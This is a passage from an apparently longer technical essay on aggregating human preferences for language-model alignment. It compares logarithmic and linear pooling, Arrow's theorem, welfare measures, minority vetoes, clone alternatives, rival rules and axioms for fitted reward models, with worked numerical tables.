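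The axiom is therefore a reason to use weights that sum to one, and a reason against the plain product. Both the logarithmic and linear pools satisfy it, so it gives no reason to choose the logarithmic pool over the linear one.

The rule's appeal also depends on why people's choices vary. If people each pick A 60% of the time because they like variety, the group should also pick A 60% of the time. But if they always prefer A on reflection and sometimes click B carelessly, the group should pick A every time, and a rule that sharpens their shared distribution would suit them better.

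People can also agree on how often they want a kind of response but disagree about which response of that kind they want. Suppose two people each want half of a chatbot's greetings to include a poem, but each strongly favours a different poem. If their probabilities match those of the two detectives earlier, the logarithmic pool includes a poem only 22% of the time, whereas the linear pool includes one 50% of the time. The linear pool satisfies eventwise independence, which Dietrich and List trace to the democratic idea that a group's opinion on an issue should depend only on its members' opinions on that issue. This idea is more persuasive for deciding how often to include a poem than for answering a question of fact, where opinions on other matters can be informative.

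### Relative probabilities and Arrow's theorem

Under the logarithmic pool, the pooled odds of A against B depend only on each person's odds of A against B. For preferences, this resembles the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, a condition in Kenneth Arrow's 1951 impossibility theorem. Conitzer and colleagues explain that Arrow considered rules that turn any set of individual rankings into a group ranking. With three or more alternatives, any such rule that respects unanimous preferences and ranks A against B using only people's rankings of A against B must always copy the same person's ranking.

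Most voting rules escape by letting other alternatives matter, and they do so in different ways. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters:

| Number of voters | 4 | 4 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First choice | A | A | B | C | C |
| Second choice | B | C | C | A | B |
| Third choice | C | B | A | B | A |

Borda count chooses C. Instant runoff, which eliminates the alternative with the fewest first choices and transfers its votes, chooses A. Ranked pairs, which drops the narrowest majority in a cycle, chooses B.

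The logarithmic pool avoids Arrow's theorem in another way, by using the strength of preferences as well as their order. It ranks responses by average reward, respects unanimous preferences, ignores irrelevant alternatives and has no dictator. However, it needs much more information. The table does not contain enough to calculate a logarithmic pool, and even if we knew everyone's choice probabilities, the result would mean little unless we could compare the strength of different people's preferences.

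Ignoring irrelevant alternatives is useful when the set of responses is arbitrary, as when a developer samples a few for annotators to judge. In the running example, the odds of A against B are 0.29 under the logarithmic pool, with or without C. Under the linear pool they are 0.82 with C and 0.49 without it, because removing C raises source 2's probability for B much more than source 1's. The logarithmic pool's odds are guaranteed to stay the same only if each person also ignores irrelevant alternatives, as the Luce model assumes.

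### The utilitarian argument

The most direct argument for the rule is that it adds up how much people like each response. Lee and colleagues point out that economists usually combine utilities with a weighted sum, an approach associated with John Harsanyi's 1955 work. For people who fit the Luce model, the logarithmic pool ranks responses by a weighted sum of rewards.

The sum also penalises responses that someone strongly dislikes. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3 in the running example, the logarithmic pool still ranked letter B first, whereas the linear pool ranked A first even though source 2 rated it very low.

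However, a utilitarian who maximised the sum would always give the highest-scoring response and would have no use for the rest of the distribution. The pool maximises average reward plus entropy, so the argument also needs a reason to value variety. We can work out the most that this variety costs. If r̄ is the average reward and P is the pool over m responses, then

$$\mathbb{E}_P[\bar r] + H(P) = \log\sum_x e^{\bar r(x)} \;\ge\; \max_x \bar r(x)$$

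Since entropy cannot exceed log m, where m is the number of possible responses, the pool's expected reward is within log m of the best possible. In the condolence letter example, always choosing B gets an average reward of 2.94 and the pool gets 2.49, a difference of 0.45, compared with a limit of 1.10. For 100-token responses from a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the limit is about 1,037, which is too large to be useful. A language model would need a reference policy or some other restriction to keep the loss in reward small.

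### Lee and colleagues' measure of welfare

Lee and colleagues go further. As described earlier, they treat log probabilities as utilities and show that a logarithmic pool, unlike a linear one, can sometimes leave every member better off. The *welfare gap* is the member's expected utility under the pool P minus their expected utility under their own distribution pᵢ:

$$\Delta_i = \sum_x \big(P(x)-p_i(x)\big)\log p_i(x) = H(p_i) - \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,p_i) - H(P)$$

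The paper, from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, is about components of a neural network. Lee and colleagues chose log probability as their measure because networks train on it. Extending the measure to people relies on the Luce model to turn choice probabilities into utilities.

With two outcomes, the gap has a simple form. If the member gives the first outcome a probability of xᵢ and the pool gives it x, then

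$$\Delta_i = (x-x_i)\log\frac{x_i}{1-x_i}$$

A member gains only if the pool gives the member's favoured outcome a higher probability than the member does. The pool lies between the two members' probabilities, so they cannot both gain. If they give the first outcome 90% and 60%, the equal-weight pool gives it 79%, so the member at 60% gains 0.08 and the member at 90% loses 0.25. If they favour different outcomes, both lose.

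With a third outcome, both people can gain from pooling. Suppose person 1 gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.299, 0.700 and 0.001, and person 2 gives them 0.001, 0.700 and 0.299. The geometric means are 0.017 for A and C and 0.700 for B, which rescale to about 0.024, 0.953 and 0.024. Pooling raises each person's expected utility from −0.62 to −0.53.

The next table gives the same measure for other policies, to test whether the pool has really found a compromise that benefits both.

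| Policy | A | B | C | Change in person 1's measured welfare |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person 1's own distribution | 0.299 | 0.700 | 0.001 | 0 |
| Linear pool | 0.150 | 0.700 | 0.150 | −0.85 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.024 | 0.953 | 0.024 | +0.09 |
| Person 1's distribution, squared and rescaled | 0.154 | 0.846 | < 0.001 | +0.13 |
| Always B | 0 | 1 | 0 | +0.26 |

Squaring person 1's own distribution raises measured welfare more than pooling does, without using anyone else's preferences. Always choosing B raises it further. Measured welfare goes up under any policy that concentrates on a favoured outcome, and the two people gain from pooling because the pool is more concentrated than either person's distribution.

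By the entropy formula, a member can gain only if the pool has less entropy than the member's own distribution, because KL divergence is never negative. A linear pool has at least as much entropy as its members have on average, so the members' weighted average gap cannot be positive and they cannot all gain.

Whether this concentration is a real benefit depends again on why people's choices vary. If person 1 picks A three times in ten by mistake, more of B is an improvement, but if they like to have A sometimes, the measure should include the value of variety. Adding entropy to the expected utility on both sides changes the gap to −KL(P‖pᵢ), which is never positive, so no pool of any kind can make anyone better off than their own distribution.

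Lee and colleagues also prove that a member can gain from pooling even though one of the parts that make up that member loses. Suppose person 1 is itself the equal-weight logarithmic pool of two people, one with probabilities of about 0.681, 0.319 and 0.0005, and the other with 0.079, 0.920 and 0.0013. Their pooled distribution gains 0.09 by joining person 2, but the two people lose 0.65 and 0.01 respectively. A developer who pools countries or political groups could therefore report a gain for every group while individuals in those groups lose.

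### Minorities and vetoes

The logarithmic pool can almost eliminate a minority's favourite response. Suppose 90% of people favour one response and 10% favour another, and everyone gives their own favourite the same probability.

| Probability each person gives their favourite | Minority's favourite, linear pool | Minority's favourite, logarithmic pool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.90 | 18% | 15% |
| 0.99 | 11% | 2.5% |
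| 0.999 | 10% | 0.4% |

As both sides become more certain of their preferences, the probability that the linear pool gives to the minority's preferred answer approaches the minority's share of the population, while the probability under the logarithmic pool approaches zero. Conitzer and colleagues note that fairness may be a reason not to always give the same answer to a controversial question, and by that standard the linear pool is better.

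One reply is that the logarithmic pool protects minorities who care more than the majority does. If the majority gives its favourite a probability of 0.6 and the minority gives its own 0.999, the minority's favourite gets 58% under the logarithmic pool, compared with 46% under the linear pool. This helps people whose preferences are unusually strong, but not those who are merely outnumbered. For the latter, Conitzer and colleagues suggest selecting several answers that together represent the voters and listing them in a single response. A developer could also give different users different policies, which avoids pooling wherever one person's response does not affect others.

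The veto is easier to justify for preferences than for beliefs, because a person who gives a response zero probability may find it intolerable, whereas a source that rules out the truth is mistaken. Lee and colleagues describe the veto as protection against outcomes that a member detests. But every member can veto any response. One person could veto any mention of evolution and another any denial of it, leaving only responses that avoid the subject.

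One person's very small probability is less of a threat in a large group. If 999 people out of 1,000 give a response 90%, the remaining person would have to give it about one in 10⁹⁵³ to bring the pool down to 50%. No one could express such a preference by choosing between responses, but a reward model could produce one by extrapolating. An exact zero vetoes a response in a group of any size. Setting a minimum probability for every response would remove that veto, but it would also override sincere refusals.

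### Copies of a response

Social choice theorists call near-identical alternatives *clones*, and usually want a rule to treat a set of clones much like a single alternative. Copying a source does not change the pooled result if the copies split its weight, but copies of a response are harder to handle because the result depends on how people react to them.

Suppose we add a second version of letter A to the running example and pool the two sources with equal weights.

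| How the sources treat the two versions of A | Either version of A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One version only | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.18 |
| Each version keeps A's reward | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.15 |
| Each source divides its probability for A equally | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.18 |
| Source 1 divides it 5 to 1, source 2 divides it 1 to 5 | 0.14 | 0.67 | 0.19 |

The change in the second row comes from the Luce model, which treats the copy as a new option and gives it as much probability as the original. A linear pool of Luce distributions would shift too. The change in the last row comes from the logarithmic pool, which lowers an option's total probability when people disagree about its versions. A linear pool would leave the total for A unchanged. Grouping near copies before pooling would help in both cases, but someone would have to decide which responses count as the same.

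Clones also affect reward models fit to mixed labels, because the fit follows Borda count. Among the 23 voters above, C leads B by 25 points to 24. If we add a copy of B and voters split evenly between the two versions, B gets 35.5 points and C gets 35, so B leads although nobody's preferences have changed. Giving each version half the weight in the fit restores C's lead. According to *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026), Procaccia and colleagues (2025) proved that weighted maximum likelihood resists clones while keeping other desirable properties of the standard fit. Their result is about fitting one reward model, and it does not make a logarithmic pool of people robust to clones.

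### Three rival rules

The linear pool is one alternative. Another is *max-min welfare*, which chooses the policy that gives the worst-off person the highest expected reward. A third is the *von Neumann winner*, a policy that a randomly chosen person prefers to any other policy at least half the time. It is the equilibrium of Nash learning without the KL penalty, and it always exists, even when majority preferences form a cycle.

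Suppose 90% of people give rewards of 6 to response M, 4 to a compromise K, and 0 to response N. The other 10% give 0 to M, 4 to K, and 6 to N.

| | M | K | N | Majority's expected reward | Minority's expected reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 5.6 | 0.8 |
| Linear pool | 0.79 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 5.2 | 1.0 |
| Max-min welfare | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
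| Von Neumann winner | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6.0 | 0 |

Max-min welfare protects the minority best, the von Neumann winner gives it no weight, and the linear and logarithmic pools fall in between. The logarithmic pool gives more probability to the compromise than the linear pool does, but much less to N.

Max-min welfare requires the strongest comparison between people. Subtracting 4 from all the minority's rewards would not change any of their choices, but the minority would be worse off under K, and the max-min policy would become one third K and two thirds N. This shift does not affect the logarithmic pool, but that pool does need differences in reward to be on a common scale. The von Neumann winner and the linear pool need no common scale of reward, since they average people's choice probabilities.

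One person with extreme preferences can determine the outcome under max-min welfare, and can veto a response under the logarithmic pool by giving it a probability of zero. The linear pool limits each person's influence to their weight. Each person's influence on the comparison probabilities that determine the von Neumann winner is limited in the same way, although a small change in those probabilities can still switch the winner when a comparison is close to even. Exact copies of a response cause no problem for max-min welfare, which cannot be raised by adding them, or for the von Neumann winner, which can divide the original's probability among them.

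These comparisons assume that we know everyone's rewards. *Distortion of AI Alignment*, by Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, studies distortion, which concerns how much average utility can be lost when we see only which of two responses people choose. Let utilities lie between 0 and 1, and let a person's log-odds of choosing one response over another be ten times the difference in utility. Suppose 10% of people value *b* at 1 and *a* at 0, while the other 90% value *a* at 0.023 and *b* at 0. People then choose *a* 50.2% of the time, so both RLHF and the von Neumann winner rank *a* first. But *a*'s average utility is 0.021 and *b*'s is 0.1, so choosing *a* loses almost four fifths of the average utility that *b* would give.

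A logarithmic pool of the individuals' choice probabilities would give b 69%, because it would use information that is missing from the labels. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang's finding that Nash learning has the best possible guarantee therefore applies to learning a policy from comparisons. It does not show that Nash learning is better than pooling when each person's rewards are known.

### Axioms for a single reward model

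Most social-choice results on RLHF concern fitting one reward model. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) study rewards that are weighted sums of a response's features, and test two axioms. *Pareto optimality* requires the model to rank response *a* above response *b* if everyone does. *Pairwise majority consistency* requires it to follow the majority on every pair whenever a reward of this form can do so. They prove that fitting with the Bradley-Terry loss, or any of a broad class of convex losses, can violate both.

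To illustrate the violation of Pareto optimality, suppose four answers differ in accuracy and formality. Everyone gives accuracy a weight of 1, but 40% of people give formality a weight of 10 and the other 60% give it a weight of −10. We fit a Bradley-Terry model to their rankings, with every pair of answers equally represented.

| | Accuracy | Formality | Reward for the 40% | Reward for the 60% | Average reward | Fitted reward |
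| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Q | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| R | 1 | 0.5 | 6 | −4 | 0 | −0.24 |
| S | 0 | 2 | 20 | −20 | −4 | −0.51 |

Everyone prefers Q to P, but the fitted model ranks P higher. The model has only two weights to fit six comparisons, and a negative weight on accuracy helps it match the divided opinions about R and S. The negative weight only slightly worsens the fit on P and Q, because they are nearly identical.

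The logarithmic pool does not have this problem. If everyone prefers Q to P, then Q has the higher average reward, and if each person's reward is a weighted sum of the same features, so is the average. But the pool violates pairwise majority consistency, because a minority with strong preferences can outweigh a majority with weak ones. Anyone who regards that axiom as essential must also reject the utilitarian argument.

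Ge and colleagues also prove that no rule of this kind can guarantee Pareto optimality if it uses only the majority preference in each pair. Their rule satisfies both axioms. It fills the ranking from the top, favouring responses that win the most majority comparisons. At each position, it skips any response that a weighted sum of features could not place there without contradicting a unanimous preference. The rule assumes that each person's ranking fits a weighted sum of the features.

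*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) asks whether a larger reward model or better comparison data could restore Pareto optimality without abandoning ordinary training. According to a summary by Nasipuri and colleagues, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) found that replacing weighted sums with polynomials of limited degree does not prevent violations of Pareto optimality. They also found that Pareto optimality holds if the comparisons cover every direction in the feature space evenly, although pairwise majority consistency can still fail. Real comparisons come from responses that models generate, so covering the space evenly would take deliberate effort.

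Nasipuri and colleagues instead measure how far a reward has to depart from a weighted sum to satisfy the axioms. They add an adjustment to each response's reward and use linear programming to minimise the total. The right adjustment is unknown for responses outside the data, so developers can only use the unadjusted reward on new responses. A second version of the method therefore also penalises violations by the unadjusted reward. On a dataset of deliberation with labels from individual annotators, the unadjusted reward from this version had about 16% fewer violations than a Bradley-Terry fit. Nasipuri and colleagues also found an incorrect value in Ge and colleagues' proof, which they say can be corrected without changing the result.

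Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) ask in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* why RLHF works well despite these failures. They consider an unrestricted reward model and assume that only one annotator labels each pair, so every observed preference is zero or one. Under these assumptions, they prove that the fitted model satisfies pairwise majority consistency and ranks first any response that beats every other. These guarantees are limited because the "majority" for each pair is the one person who labelled it, who may disagree with most of the population. For data with several labels per pair, they propose replacing the labels with the majority's choice before fitting. The model then ranks responses by how many majority comparisons they win, which satisfies Pareto optimality and the majority axioms but discards the size of each majority.

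Xiao and colleagues argue that an axiom for language models should concern the distribution of responses as well as their ranking. They revive preference matching, which requires the policy to reproduce the proportions in the population's comparisons whenever a single Bradley-Terry model fits them. With only two responses, such a model always exists, and the linear pool satisfies the axiom. The logarithmic pool generally does not. For the earlier annotators with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.40, it gives 89%, while the axiom requires 69.5%.
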